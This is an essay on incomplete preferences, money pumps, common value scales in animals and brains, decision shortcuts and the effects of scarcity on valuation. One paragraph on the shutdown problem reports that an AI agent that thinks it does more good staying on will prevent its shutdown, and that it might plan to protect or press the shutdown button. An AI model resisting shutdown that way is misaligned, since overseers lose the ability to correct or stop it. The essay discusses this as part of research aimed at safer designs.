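*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reports the philosopher Elliott Thornley's answer to the pump in which the agent loses its dollar. He points out that an agent can avoid such losses if it never accepts something it likes less than an option it turned down earlier. After trading a mushroom pizza and $1 for a pepperoni pizza, the agent must refuse to trade the pepperoni for a mushroom pizza alone. Refusing doesn't go against its preferences, because it doesn't prefer mushroom to pepperoni.

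The rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, as long as those preferences are transitive (if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z), it knows which offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turned down X and now has to choose between Y, which it likes less than X, and Z, which it likes less than Y. The rule would forbid Y and leave only Z. But an agent that saw this coming would have taken X, because it prefers X to both Y and Z.

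Sami Petersen gives a more general version in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent may pick any whole plan that is acceptable to it now, unless another such plan was strictly better at an earlier point. All his results assume that the agent's preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference, but they differ in how far ahead the agent looks.

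| How the agent chooses | Foresight and memory | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Treats each choice as if it were the only one | Neither | If outcomes are certain, its preferences never force it into a sure loss, but it may drift into one |
| Picks the best plan, and may pick again later | Knows the possible choices ahead and remembers earlier plans | No sure loss or missed sure gain, if the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it |
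| Predicts its own later choices and works backwards | As above, plus predictions of its own behaviour | No sure loss or missed sure gain, even if those chances do depend on its plans |
| Fixes a plan at the start and keeps to it | Knows the possible choices ahead and remembers its plan | The same, because it never leaves a plan that it judged acceptable |

The agents in the last three rows use Petersen's rule. He proves the results in the first three rows and treats the fourth as following from the definition.

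The rule also keeps an agent that knows both offers from refusing a sure gain, as the committee did. The agent can see that keeping its mushroom pizza is worse than ending up with mushroom plus $1, so it accepts the pepperoni pizza. It may then keep the pepperoni or trade it for mushroom plus $1. Either way, it hasn't missed a sure gain, and it still doesn't rank the toppings. An agent that didn't know about the second offer might refuse the first and regret it, but Petersen blames this on the agent's ignorance, since an agent with complete preferences could make the same mistake.

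### Gustafsson's forcing pump

Gustafsson thinks that only the options still available should guide an agent's choice, not the ones it has turned down. He concludes that an agent should avoid situations in which it might later choose badly, and he uses this principle to build a money pump that agents with gaps in their preferences can't escape.

Suppose an agent starts with a mushroom pizza and $2, and has no preference between any mushroom option below and any pepperoni option. It gets these offers in order until it accepts one.

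1. Swap what it has for a mushroom pizza and $1.
2. Swap what it has for a mushroom pizza alone.
3. Swap what it has for a pepperoni pizza and $1.
4. Swap what it has for a pepperoni pizza alone.

If the agent refuses all four offers, it keeps its pizza and its $2. Gustafsson reasons backwards from the last offer, the pepperoni pizza alone, which the agent might accept because it doesn't prefer what it has. As a precaution, it would therefore accept the third offer, pepperoni with $1, since refusing could lead to pepperoni alone and could not lead to anything it prefers. The second offer is then in effect a choice between mushroom alone and pepperoni with $1, and the agent might choose either. So refusing the first offer, mushroom with $1, could lead to mushroom alone, which is worse, and could not lead to anything the agent prefers. The agent accepts the first offer and pays $1 for a pizza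 it could have kept for free.

An agent that follows Thornley's rule won't take pepperoni alone after refusing pepperoni with $1, so it can safely refuse every offer and keep its $2. The dispute is therefore about whether past options may influence present choices. Gustafsson's objection to sunk costs has some force against the rule as an account of ideal rationality, but it doesn't show that real agents with gaps in their preferences must waste resources. An agent that remembers what it turned down keeps its money, whether or not its reasons are rational. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also sides with Thornley and Petersen, and adds that many decision theorists don't think rationality requires complete preferences.

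### Whether memory fills the gaps

Thornley's rule might remove gaps in preference in another way. An agent that gave up mushroom plus $1 for pepperoni will refuse mushroom alone from then on, so it seems to prefer pepperoni. After enough refusals like this, the agent might act as if it ranked every option.

Petersen and Eric Chen reply with an argument rather than a proof, for cases where the agent knows what choices it will face. They imagine a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict that it will end up there, but this doesn't mean it preferred hay when it set out.

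Petersen's proofs cover choices the agent did not foresee, but they leave out chance events. Gaps can close only if new options appear, and even then only up to a limit. Suppose the options fall into classes, so that the agent can compare any two in the same class but no two from different classes. Then at least one option from each class always remains open to it.

That assumption rules out many ordinary hard choices. Someone who can't rank a legal career against a musical one might find the musical career clearly better if it paid an extra $1 million a year. The better-paid musical career is then comparable with both original careers, so the assumption would put all three in one class, even though the original two aren't comparable with each other. Petersen's limit therefore doesn't apply to gaps that a large enough improvement would overcome.

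Wentworth objected that under Petersen's rule the agent still fills the gaps in its preferences, but all at once. It picks a plan at the start, then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen answered that if the agent faced the same choice again, it might pick differently. Both points seem right, because an observer who sees the agent once can describe its choices with a single score, while one who sees it start afresh many times may find that no single ranking explains why it sometimes takes pepperoni and sometimes mushroom with $1.

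The difference matters to Thornley because he wants to use gaps in preference to make AI systems safer. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he has shown that under certain conditions, including transitive preferences, an agent that thinks it can do more good by staying on will prevent people from shutting it down. An agent with no preference about when it is shut down might not give anything up to influence the timing. Wentworth worries that it might start by choosing a plan that involves protecting or pressing the shutdown button, and then carry it out. Petersen replied that Thornley's proposal has further requirements to prevent this, but had not yet worked out how they combine with his own rule.

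### Where scarcity comes in

None of these arguments depends on how scarce resources are. Gustafsson sets aside how likely an agent is to meet a money pump, because he thinks being rational should not be a matter of luck. Anyone arguing that scarcity pushes agents towards a common currency has to consider that likelihood.

If an agent misses n gains a year, each worth g dollars, and the shadow price of its budget is λ, it loses roughly n × g × λ of what it values each year, as long as the total is small compared with its budget. When the clinic-and-library foundation has $120,000, λ is zero, so it loses nothing by missing gains. When it has $80,000, library readers lose 12 minutes of opening time if it misses one $10 gain and 200 hours if it misses a thousand. A person choosing a career may face only a few such offers in a lifetime, but a trading firm could face thousands in a day.

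A loss also puts pressure on an agent's preferences only if it has some further effect, such as leading the agent to notice and adapt, or allowing more efficient agents to displace it. Displacement can be slow. Suppose two funds start equal, and one grows by 5% a year while the other misses some gains and grows by 4%. After 50 years, the first holds only about 62% of their combined wealth. The pressure would be much greater if funds had to stay among the largest to survive.

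Competition may even protect agents whose preferences do not fit expected utility theory. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites Laibson and Yariv on how competitive markets protect such preferences, and von Widekind on how evolution can sustain them. Markets might protect them because rivals can undercut a trader who sells customers a series of trades that returns them to where they started, only poorer. This would protect an agent from sure losses, but would not make it accept gains that it refuses. No proof discussed here shows that competition eliminates preference gaps, and competition could just as well favour agents that keep their gaps and remember what they turned down.

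Refusing a trade isn't always wasteful. A parent might once have been equally happy to have a different child, but would now refuse to exchange their child for the other child plus $1. If attachment is part of what the parent values, they lose nothing they care about by refusing.

Limited computing power gives agents a reason to leave gaps in their preferences. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) lists lack of time and the amount of computation required among the reasons a comparison may stay unresolved. An agent that fills its gaps hastily may also create cycles, which are worse than gaps because they can force it into a loss. If it tossed a coin to rank each pair among three options, it would have a one-in-four chance of creating a cycle. With ten options and 45 pairs, its chance of avoiding every cycle would be about one in ten million.

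Gustafsson replies that an agent can have complete preferences without comparing every pair in advance. A calculator uses a small procedure to work out each sum when asked, rather than storing the sum of every pair of numbers. An agent could likewise score each option when it comes up, and scores can't produce cycles. This is a good answer if the agent can score options with little computation and still respect its existing preferences. Wentworth describes a way to do this for a finite list of options when the preferences contain no cycles. The agent arranges the options so that each comes after everything it likes less, then uses their positions as scores. But the agent must know all its existing preferences, and this method orders unranked options arbitrarily.

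Limited memory has the opposite effect. Petersen's rule requires an agent to remember the plans it could have followed, and the list grows with every choice. An agent with one fixed score can forget them all, because nothing it turned down affects how it ranks the options it still has. An agent that can neither remember its past options nor find a reliable score can still avoid sure losses by refusing trades between options it cannot rank, but it will miss some gains.

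## Limited time to act and limited capacity to think

Agents have to divide other resources besides money among their values. Animals and people have a limited number of hours, and a body that can do only a few things at once. They have a reason to compare their values because their time to act is limited, but a lack of time to think can lead them to avoid the comparison.

### One body, several needs

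A hungry and thirsty animal may detect food on one side of its head and water on the other. It has only one mouth, so it can't have both at once. The philosopher David Spurrett (2018), in *Affording Affordances*, argues that this is an economic problem in the strict sense, because the animal could use its scarce time, energy and body parts in different ways. Baum (2015), in *Driven by Consequences*, treats all behaviour as the division of limited time among competing activities.

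Early in the twentieth century, the physiologist Charles Sherrington argued that reflexes competing for the same muscles converge on a "final common path", where only one gains control. David McFarland and Richard Sibly later made a similar argument about whole activities, such as feeding and drinking. In *Philosophers should be interested in 'common currency' claims*, Spurrett (2014) explains that such a bottleneck makes it more likely that a unified measure of value helps determine which activity gets through. Eating and drinking both use the mouth, for example, so a simple solution is to give hunger and thirst each a strength and act on the stronger one.

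However, a bottleneck guarantees only that one activity wins. Two people who reach a narrow door together can settle who goes first by age, by taking turns or by shoving. In *On the neural computation of utility*, Shizgal and Conover (1996) make the stronger claim that "orderly choice" is possible only if a single dimension represents the utility of everything competing for the animal's behaviour. According to Spurrett, they mean choice that efficiently trades off rewards of different sizes and kinds.

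### Sugar against brain stimulation

Shizgal and Conover based their claim on experiments with rats. They fitted each rat with an electrode in a part of the brain where stimulation is rewarding, and with a tube that delivered concentrated sugar solution to its mouth. A drain in the stomach let the solution run out so the rat didn't fill up. The rat could touch one spout for a squirt of sugar solution or another for a burst of electrical pulses, and could choose again two seconds later. Each trial lasted two minutes. The amount of sugar stayed the same, while the number of pulses varied from trial to trial.

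One rat almost always chose sugar when the bursts of stimulation had few pulses, and stimulation when they had many. It liked the two about equally at 43 pulses. Bursts of 34 and 38 pulses were the most informative, because the rat worked for them when there was no sugar but gave them up when there was. If it took stimulation whenever the burst exceeded some threshold, it would have taken these bursts either way. Nor did it always put sugar first or always put stimulation first, because it switched from sugar to stimulation as the pulses increased.

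In another experiment, one spout delivered sugar together with a 43-pulse burst, and the other delivered only a burst. The rat needed 68 pulses to give up the combination, compared with 48 to give up sugar alone, so it valued the combination more. This doesn't show that the two values add up exactly, since a burst with twice as many pulses might not be worth twice as much to a rat.

Changes in the rats' bodies affected the two kinds of reward differently. A rat depleted of sodium by a diuretic gave up stimulation for salt water, but worked about as hard as before for stimulation alone. When the researchers closed the stomach drain, a rat that had preferred sugar plus stimulation to the same stimulation alone lost this preference within half an hour, and two others came to prefer the stimulation alone. The value of the stimulation hardly changed. Shizgal and Conover conclude that the brain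 first adjusts the value of each food, such as salt or sugar, separately according to the body's needs, and then puts the results on one scale.

These results are good evidence that rats compare sugar with stimulation. They are much weaker evidence about whether rats use the same scale for food, safety and mating. Spurrett makes a weaker claim than Shizgal and Conover. He thinks a common scale is a good way to choose efficiently, and leaves open whether it is the only way.

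Researchers can also find an exchange rate by changing how many responses an animal must make to get a reward. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* reports an experiment in which 11 rats chose between cocaine, which always required two responses, and sweetened water, which required two at first and later up to 16 times as many. The researchers looked for the number of responses at which each rat chose the two rewards equally often, and they describe such points as a common metric for very different rewards. But any animal that switches from one reward to the other as the required number rises has such a point, however it makes its choices, so the metric describes the rats' behaviour without showing that their brains contain a common scale.

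### Priorities, turns and votes

Giant sea slugs eat almost any animal matter they find, including the eggs of other sea slugs, but they don't eat their own eggs while laying them. Spurrett explains that a hormone released during laying stops the mouth from moving. Laying therefore takes priority over eating without the slug weighing a meal against its offspring. The drawback is that a slug also misses a meal when it lays its eggs beside other food.

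Spurrett's *The Descent of Preferences* (2018) turns this into a general objection to fixed priorities, which he says "leave money on the table". He also accepts that representing values takes resources. A slug that rarely has other food nearby while it is laying eggs might lose more by maintaining the machinery to weigh each meal than by missing a few.

An animal could also alternate between eating and drinking. Suppose that in one hour it can gather 10 units of food or 2 of water, and in the next hour 2 of food or 10 of water. If it divides each hour equally between eating and drinking, it gets 6 units of each. If it spends the first hour eating and the second drinking, it gets 10 of each. To do this, it has to notice which is easier to get at the moment, but it doesn't need an exchange rate between food and water.

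A fixed timetable works badly if a predator appears during the time set aside for drinking. Many animals switch between modes, such as foraging and defending territory, but Spurrett points out that the decision to switch has its own benefits and drawbacks. An animal that always fled at the faintest sign of a predator would not have to compare fear with thirst, but it would often go thirsty when there was no real danger.

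An animal that serves its most urgent need first still has to measure its needs on one scale to tell, for example, whether hunger is more urgent than thirst. Spurrett makes a similar point about "drives", which he thinks do the same job as preferences if they represent the strength of each need. A scale of urgency could still be much cruder than a common currency for everything the animal values.

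Voting uses even less information. Suppose an animal can go to one of three places, which differ in how well they serve three needs.

| Place | Food | Water | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berry patch | best | worst | middle |
| Stream | middle | best | worst |
| Burrow | worst | middle | best |

If an animal prefers whichever of two places better serves most of its needs, it will choose the berry patch over the stream for food and safety, the stream over the burrow for food and water, and the burrow over the berry patch for water and safety. An animal that compared the places two at a time could keep moving in a circle and waste the time it was trying to divide among those needs.

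Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that this problem is general. With three or more options, no rule for combining rankings can always give a consistent overall ranking while respecting unanimity, ranking any two options only by how each value ranks those two, and letting no single value determine the result. Strict priority avoids the circle by letting one value determine the result, while a common currency does so by using more than rankings, such as how much more food the berry patch has.

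So an animal with one body can decide what to do next without a common currency. The argument for having one is that the alternatives waste time or miss opportunities, and the more often they do, the stronger the argument.

### The dispute about the brain

In *The root of all value*, Levy and Glimcher (2012) find the theoretical argument for a common currency convincing, but treat it as a reason to look for one in the brain, not as proof that one exists. They combined 13 brain-imaging studies whose rewards included money, food, drink, pain relief, social reputation and attractive faces. Across these studies, activity in part of the ventromedial prefrontal and orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead and above the eyes, tracked how much people valued the rewards.

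Levy and Glimcher recognise that this isn't enough to show a common currency. A region could respond more strongly to better food and to larger sums of money without putting food and money on the same scale. If it uses one scale, it should be equally active whenever a person finds an amount of food and an amount of money equally desirable. They found only two studies with evidence of this kind. One compared money with time spent looking at attractive faces, and the other compared money with food. In both, brain activity fitted the exchange rates that people's choices implied. The food study, *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (2011), also found that partly separate networks handle different rewards before converging.

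All the reviewed experiments included money. People have a lot of practice at putting prices on food, and may not compare friendship with safety in the same way. Shuster and Levy (2018), in *Common Sense in Choice*, later found that the front part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracks the value of a lottery whether people see its description or hear it. A program trained on brain activity from the visual lotteries could also decode the value of the spoken ones. This rules out a signal tied to one sense, but the study didn't test whether the brain compares different kinds of value.

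Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, accept that the brain may sometimes calculate values, but doubt that it usually does so to make choices. They point to an early experiment in which neurons responded to the same reward weakly when the alternative was better and strongly when it was worse. Defenders of a common currency can reply that neurons have a limited range of firing rates, so they adjust their firing to the rewards on offer. Hayden and Niv think it is simpler to suppose that these neurons reflect a preference, in which case the recorded activity would result from the comparison it was meant to explain.

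They also object that neurons might encode which reward is on offer rather than how much it is worth. When an experiment uses only a few rewards, some neurons will by chance fire most for the best one. To rule this out, they propose testing whether two offers of 0.05 millilitres of juice produce the same activity as one offer of 0.10 millilitres. They knew of no study that had done this.

Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021) provide a partial answer in *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*. Their monkeys chose between bundles that each contained two rewards. As the monkeys consumed more, one reward lost value faster than the other, and the activity of neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex changed accordingly. Neurons that encoded only the identity of each reward should not have responded this way. But the result doesn't separate value from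 preference, because the monkeys' choices changed along with the neurons' activity.

Hayden and Niv also describe how an animal can learn what to do without learning what each action is worth. Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. An animal that strengthens its tendency to repeat actions that turn out better than expected may end up always choosing the third, with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0. You can't tell from these strengths that the fourth action is just as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

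People sometimes behave as if they had learned in this way. In an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues, which Hayden and Niv describe, people learned to pick the better of two options that sometimes brought rewards, and the better of two that sometimes brought punishments. When they then had to choose between the worse rewarding option and the better punishing one, they tended to choose the punishing one, which they had learned to favour over its original alternative. Someone who compared the two on one scale of value should have chosen the rewarding option.

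This is the most persuasive evidence in Hayden and Niv's paper, but learning without values for each action may still require a common currency at an earlier stage. If one action brings food and another brings water, the animal needs a signal of how much better or worse each outcome was than expected. Hayden and Niv concede that theories of this kind of learning presuppose a common currency for rewards in this sense, but add that the rewards need not be consistent or transitive.

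*Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* denies that people have a universal scale even for everyday choices. In its example, a university has to choose between two job candidates. One has a citation score of 62 and a teaching rating of 4 out of 10, and the other scores 40 and 7. If research and teaching have no common measure, the university can't weigh 22 points on the citation score against 3 on the teaching rating. It must decide by one value, picking either the better researcher or the better teacher, or count how many values favour each candidate.

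On this view, someone who chooses fries when hungry and sorbet when thirsty has changed which value matters. A single score that depends on the person's state would explain the change equally well. In *State Dependent Valuation*, people chose between 50 cents for certain and lotteries for food or water. Among those who made the same choice every time, more took the money when they weren't hungry or thirsty, and more took the lottery when they were. Their choices put only a bound on any exchange rate between money and food or water, but people whose choices varied did seem to trade one against the other.

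The paper is less convincing when it argues that a common currency would require a fixed trade-off between attributes, because an agent that maximizes the product of its values has a common currency even though the trade-off between them changes. A better argument comes from experiments in which adding a third option reverses people's preference between the other two, since no fixed score can explain those reversals. The paper predicts that the reversals would disappear if people knew which value to choose by, but it offers this only as a thought experiment.

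The brain can probably compare some different rewards on one scale, particularly when money is involved, but the evidence doesn't show that people do this in most of their choices.

### Fewer rates to remember

Limited memory gives an agent a separate reason to use a common unit. An agent with ten values would have to remember 45 exchange rates if it stored one for every pair. If it measured nine of the values in units of the tenth, it would need to remember only nine rates and could work out the other 36, just as the rate between an orange and a plum in Yudkowsky's example followed from the value of each in apples. In general, n values form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, but the agent needs to store only n − 1 rates. With 100 values, that is 99 rates instead of 4,950.

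The agent could also remember only nine rates without a single standard, by listing its values and remembering how each compares with the next. But errors build up along the list. If each of the nine rates is 10% too high, the rate between the first value and the last will be 136% too high. With a single standard, any comparison uses at most two of the remembered rates, so errors of 10% can make the result at most about 22% too high.

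This shows that a common unit is a compact way to store exchange rates, but not that an agent needs them. An agent with strict priorities only has to remember the order of its values. An agent whose exchange rates depend on how much it already has needs more than one number for each value, so a common unit may save it less memory.

The economist Arthur Robson made an evolutionary argument for a common scale in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (2001). Evolution could give an animal a stored response to each situation, but natural selection can refine a response only if the situation recurs over many generations. Outcomes such as eating and drinking recur constantly, while the circumstances in which an animal can achieve them keep changing. Robson argued that an animal will cope better with new situations if evolution fixes how much it values each outcome and the animal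 learns which actions are likely to produce them.

Suppose there are ten kinds of outcome, and each option offers one of them with one of ten probabilities. That makes 100 possible options and 4,950 pairs. An animal that relied on stored responses would need one for each pair, while an animal with a utility function needs only ten scores, which it can multiply by the probabilities it has learned. It can then choose sensibly between two options that none of its ancestors faced together.

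Robson's argument works best against stored responses. It is weaker against rules such as "drink first when dehydrated", which can also guide an animal in an unfamiliar place. Inherited scores may be a poor guide when the outcomes themselves change. For example, Spurrett notes that animals in experiments will work for sweeteners that provide no nutrition.

*The Descent of Preferences* makes a related argument with a more cautious conclusion. Spurrett thinks selection tends to favour representations of value when an animal lives in a complex environment and can do many things with different costs and returns. But he thinks no organism represents the value of everything completely and consistently, because doing so has its own costs.

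### Deciding by one value

Even when an agent has a set of exchange rates between its values, using them takes time and thought. Someone who weighs five options on ten values has to look up 50 scores, multiply each by a weight, add them into five totals and compare the totals. Someone who goes by the most important value looks up five scores, picks the option with the highest, and considers another value only if there is a tie.

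John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson compared methods of choosing between options in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (1988). They divided each method into small steps, such as reading a number or adding two numbers, and simulated the results on a computer. When time was short, several shortcuts led to better choices than a full weighing that had to stop partway.

They then asked people to choose among four gambles, each with four possible cash prizes. The screen hid each figure until the person moved a cursor to it, so the researchers could see what people looked at and in what order. Some choices had no time limit, while others were limited to 15 seconds in one experiment and 25 in another. With 25 seconds, people mostly worked faster and became somewhat more selective. With 15 seconds, they also shifted towards comparing the gambles on one attribute at a time, instead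 of assessing each gamble as a whole.

Jörg Rieskamp and Ulrich Hoffrage found a similar shift in *When Do People Use Simple Heuristics, and How Can We Tell?* (1999). They gave people several facts about a group of companies and asked which company made the largest profit. When people had more time, rules that combined several facts predicted their answers best. When they had less time, the best predictor was a rule that relied on the most important fact and used others only to break ties.

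In a later test, published in 2016, Hanna Oh and colleagues had people classify combinations of cues, sometimes in less than a second. With enough time, people combined all the cues almost optimally. As the time limits tightened, they dropped the least informative cues and kept using the rest. People may therefore come to rely on one cue gradually, as they have less time, rather than switch to a separate method as soon as they are rushed.

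In all three studies, people had a single goal, such as winning money or giving the right answer, so they were ignoring information, not giving up one value for another. A person can rank facts about companies by how well they predict profits. But as *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* points out, someone whose values have no common measure has no such basis for deciding which value to consider first. The studies show that people consider less information when they are rushed, but they don't show how people choose which value will decide the matter.

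Suppose the trustees of the clinic and the library also care about friendship among the town's residents. They have one grant left and two proposals for it, and they rate each proposal out of ten on each value.

| Proposal | Health (weight 5) | Learning (weight 3) | Friendship (weight 2) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home visits by a nurse | 7 | 2 | 3 | 47 |
| Health classes at the library | 6 | 8 | 7 | 68 |

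The trustees choose the classes by a wide margin when they have time to weigh everything, but choose the home visits if they have only a few minutes and go by health alone. An observer who assumed that they always used a weighted sum would have to raise the weight on health from 5 to more than 26 to explain the second choice, even though the trustees care about health as much as before. A change in an agent's apparent exchange rate under time pressure is therefore weak evidence that its values have changed.

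The shortcut of going by one value is more reliable when the values' weights are more unequal. Suppose each option's scores on two values are independent and every score is equally likely. If the values have equal weight, going by only one of them picks the same option as a full weighing 75% of the time. If one value has nine times the weight of the other, going by the heavier one matches the full weighing 96% of the time. An agent therefore needs at least a rough idea of the weights to know when the shortcut is safe.

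### What another minute of thought is worth

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out how a computer program could decide when to stop thinking, in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991). They treated each calculation as an action, which is valuable only if it might change what the program does next. The program should continue if

expected score after more thought − expected score of the current choice > cost of the time.

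If time is scarce, this cost is its shadow price.

Suppose an agent rates one option at 10 and another at 9. Another minute of thought has a one-in-four chance of raising the second rating to 15, and will otherwise lower it to 7. The agent will switch to the second option only if its rating rises, which would gain the agent 5, so the expected gain is 1.25. Thinking for another minute is worthwhile if the agent gives up less than that by doing so. If the minute could change the second rating only to 8 or 10, it would be worth nothing, because the agent would never rate the second option higher than the first.

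Calculating these expectations also takes time. Russell and Wefald therefore used simplifications, such as judging each calculation as if the program would act immediately after it. This makes the method practical, but it can undervalue calculations that are useful only in combination.

The method requires the gain and the loss to have the same unit, but that unit need not cover everything the agent values. An ambulance dispatcher who wants the fastest route can measure both in minutes, without needing an exchange rate between speed and anything else. If another minute with the map has a one-in-four chance of revealing a route that is eight minutes shorter, it saves two minutes on average and takes one.

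People often seem to get even simple comparisons of this kind wrong. Hayden and Niv describe shoppers who spend so long choosing a brand of tuna that their time, valued at their salaries, is worth more than the money they save. Someone who earns $30 an hour and takes two minutes to save 20 cents has used $1 worth of time. Hayden and Niv think this would be surprising if the brain normally put time and money on one scale. The example is only weak evidence against a single scale, since most shoppers couldn't have spent those two minutes earning money.

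They also report that people often take longer to choose between similar options than between very different ones, even when little is at stake. The extra time may be worthwhile if the person is still unsure how good the options are, because further thought is more likely to change the choice when two options seem almost equal.

The trustees need more than the dispatcher does, because they have to compare health with learning, and both with their own free time. But rough, local rates may be enough. Suppose, as before, that they value treating a patient at between one and five library hours, and one of their own evenings at between one and eight. If an evening of research would allow the clinic to treat ten more patients on average, the gain is worth at least ten library hours and the evening at most eight, so they don't need a precise rate to see that they should do the research. If the research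 would help only two more patients, the gain would be worth between two and ten library hours. They would then have to narrow their estimates, which would use up part of the evening, or simply pick.

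## What scarcity does to people's valuations

People who are short of time consider less information when they choose. *Scarcity Frames Value* (Shah, Shafir and Mullainathan, 2015) argues that a shortage of money, however, may make people more consistent about what things are worth. Most people, it argues, have only a vague idea of what a thing is worth to them, so they look for hints, such as how expensive a shop looks. Someone on a tight budget thinks instead about what else the money could buy, which doesn't depend on the shop.

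### The price of a beer

Their main test uses a scenario from the economist Richard Thaler. You are lying on a hot beach, and a friend offers to fetch you a beer from the only place nearby that sells it. You name the highest price you would pay. Some participants read that the place was a fancy resort hotel, and others that it was a run-down grocery shop. The beer is the same, and you drink it on the beach either way.

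The researchers ran this test three times, each time dividing people at the median income, adjusted for household size.

| People analysed | Higher income: resort, shop | Lower income: resort, shop | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 149 | $6.09, $4.21 | $4.44, $5.37 | .07 |
| 578 | $6.81, $5.41 | $5.89, $5.56 | .01 |
| 1,898 | $6.80, $5.46 | $6.21, $5.71 | .003 |

In every sample, only higher-income people offered significantly more for the resort's beer. The last column shows how much the effect of location depended on income, measured as the share of the variation in offers that this dependence explains once the separate effects of income and location are set aside. That share fell from 7% in the smallest sample to 0.3% in the largest, which was the only one designed to represent the US population.

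It is safer to conclude that the location influenced lower-income people somewhat less than higher-income people than that it had no effect on them. In the largest sample, lower-income people offered 50 cents more for the resort's beer, while higher-income people offered $1.34 more. The difference among lower-income people wasn't statistically significant, but the margins of error allow for a true difference of about a dollar.

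The researchers ruled out two simpler explanations. Richer and poorer people both expected the resort to charge more, so the poorer group had not overlooked the type of seller. The pattern also appeared when the sellers were a small bar and some beachgoers with extra beer, so it didn't arise only because resort prices were higher than poorer people would consider paying.

Other scenarios gave similar results. In one, people said whether they would travel for 30 minutes to save $50 on a tablet. Among those with higher incomes, 86% would go if the tablet cost $300, but only 58% if it cost $1,000, although $50 buys the same things in both cases. Among those with lower incomes, the figures were 78% and 67%. The two groups were much closer in the representative sample, where the share fell from 71% to 51% among richer people and from 70% to 55% among poorer people. Adding a small loss to a gamble,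 which can only make it worse, also raised richer people's ratings more than poorer people's. Richer people rated a chance of winning $9 at 8.3 out of 20 on average, but at 11.6 when it came with a likely loss of five cents. Poorer people's average ratings rose from 9.2 to 10.4.

To find out whether trade-offs explain the pattern, the researchers asked about 100 people what would most influence their price for the beer. Lower-income people more often chose "other things I won't be able to buy", and higher-income people more often chose the place of purchase. A similar question about the tablet produced the same pattern. But a different group of people had given the prices, so these answers don't show that thinking about trade-offs made anyone's price steadier.

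Income is also correlated with many other differences between people, so one experiment created scarcity directly. The researchers gave 74 people either 75 or 250 seconds for a whole trivia game, then had them think about their time for either one round or the whole game. People with plenty of time felt that losing ten seconds would be a bigger loss when they had thought about a single round (8.3 on an 11-point scale, against 6.5). People with little time gave about the same rating either way. This is better evidence that scarcity is the cause, but the sample was very small, and the experiment measured how people felt about losing time, not what they chose.

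In two tests, the researchers did not find the effects of income they expected. Income made no difference to whether people would replace a lost ticket, or to how much an arbitrary number influenced the price they would pay for various goods. Each test had only about 100 participants, so it could easily have missed a small effect. In another study, the researchers expected income to make no difference, because the inconsistency arose from how people think about probabilities, and they found none. This fits their view that scarcity makes people's valuations more consistent but does not make people more careful in general.

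In a preregistered study during the COVID-19 pandemic, Isler, Yilmaz and Dulleck (2023, *Scarcity improves economic valuations when cognitively salient*) repeated the beer and computer tests with 3,442 people. The irrelevant details again tended to matter less to people with lower incomes, particularly if they were thinking about scarcity. The effect therefore seems real, but it is small in a representative sample.

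### Washing powder and salt

Most of those choices were hypothetical. In *Poor and Rational* (2020), Fehr, Fink and Jack observed real choices by 3,059 small-scale farmers in eastern Zambia over 14 months. Halfway through a survey visit, an interviewer gave the farmer one of two household items at random, such as a packet of washing powder or salt. Each was worth about a fifth of a day's farm wage. At the end of the visit, the farmer could swap it for the other. The study recorded 5,842 decisions. In 670, farmers simply chose between the two items, which showed how popular each was. In the rest, they decided whether to swap.

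Only about 35% of the farmers swapped their item, whereas half would have swapped if everyone had gone home with the item they liked better, however popular each item was. For example, if 60% preferred the powder, the half of them who received salt would swap (30% of all farmers), and so would the half of the salt-preferring 40% who received powder (another 20%). The rate hardly changed when the researchers shortened the time between the gift and the offer to swap, handed out vouchers instead of goods, drew lots in front of the farmer or announced the swap in advance.

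Farmers swapped more when they had less. The poorest fifth were about five percentage points more likely to swap than the richest fifth, but this difference was not statistically significant. The difference between seasons was clearer. Between January and March, before the harvest, average cash savings fall from over 600 kwacha to about 100, and the share of households reporting food shortages rises from under 10% to over 60%. Farmers were 7 to 12 percentage points more likely to swap in this hungry season than after a harvest, while their preference for powder over salt barely changed.

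Seasons differ in many ways, so the researchers also used a separate experiment that offered loans of maize or cash in 80 randomly chosen villages during the hungry season. Households that had received a loan two or three weeks earlier were about 18 points less likely to swap than households without one. The difference disappeared within weeks, as did most of the loan's effect on how much people ate. The 18-point estimate has a wide margin of error, however, and the loan delivery dates were not fully random.

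### Higher stakes or a strained mind

Scarcity could produce these results by making mistakes matter more. When a household's budget has a high shadow price, buying the wrong packet means giving up more of what the household cares about, so the decision deserves more attention. Scarcity could also make people worry about money, which would sharpen their focus on immediate needs and leave them less capacity for other thinking.

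Fehr and colleagues favour the first explanation, mainly because of a test that raised the stakes without making anyone poorer. After the 2015 harvest, they offered some farmers a solar lamp or 80 kwacha (about $14), worth over 20 times as much as the usual items. About 44% swapped, not significantly below the 49% the researchers expected for this pair. The rate was about ten points higher than for ordinary items in the same season, about the same increase as the hungry season produced.

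The researchers also gave some farmers tests of reasoning and attention. Wealthier farmers scored higher, but scores did not fall in the hungry season, and on the simplest tasks they rose. Scores showed no clear pattern after loans, and farmers with higher scores did not swap more. The published version by Fehr and colleagues (2022) uses the same 5,842 decisions and reaches the same conclusion, that scarcity increases what people lose by not trading and that changes in mental performance do not explain the result. The lamp experiment is good evidence that stakes matter, but it doesn't rule out a separate effect of worry on focus, because nobody measured how much attention the farmers paid.

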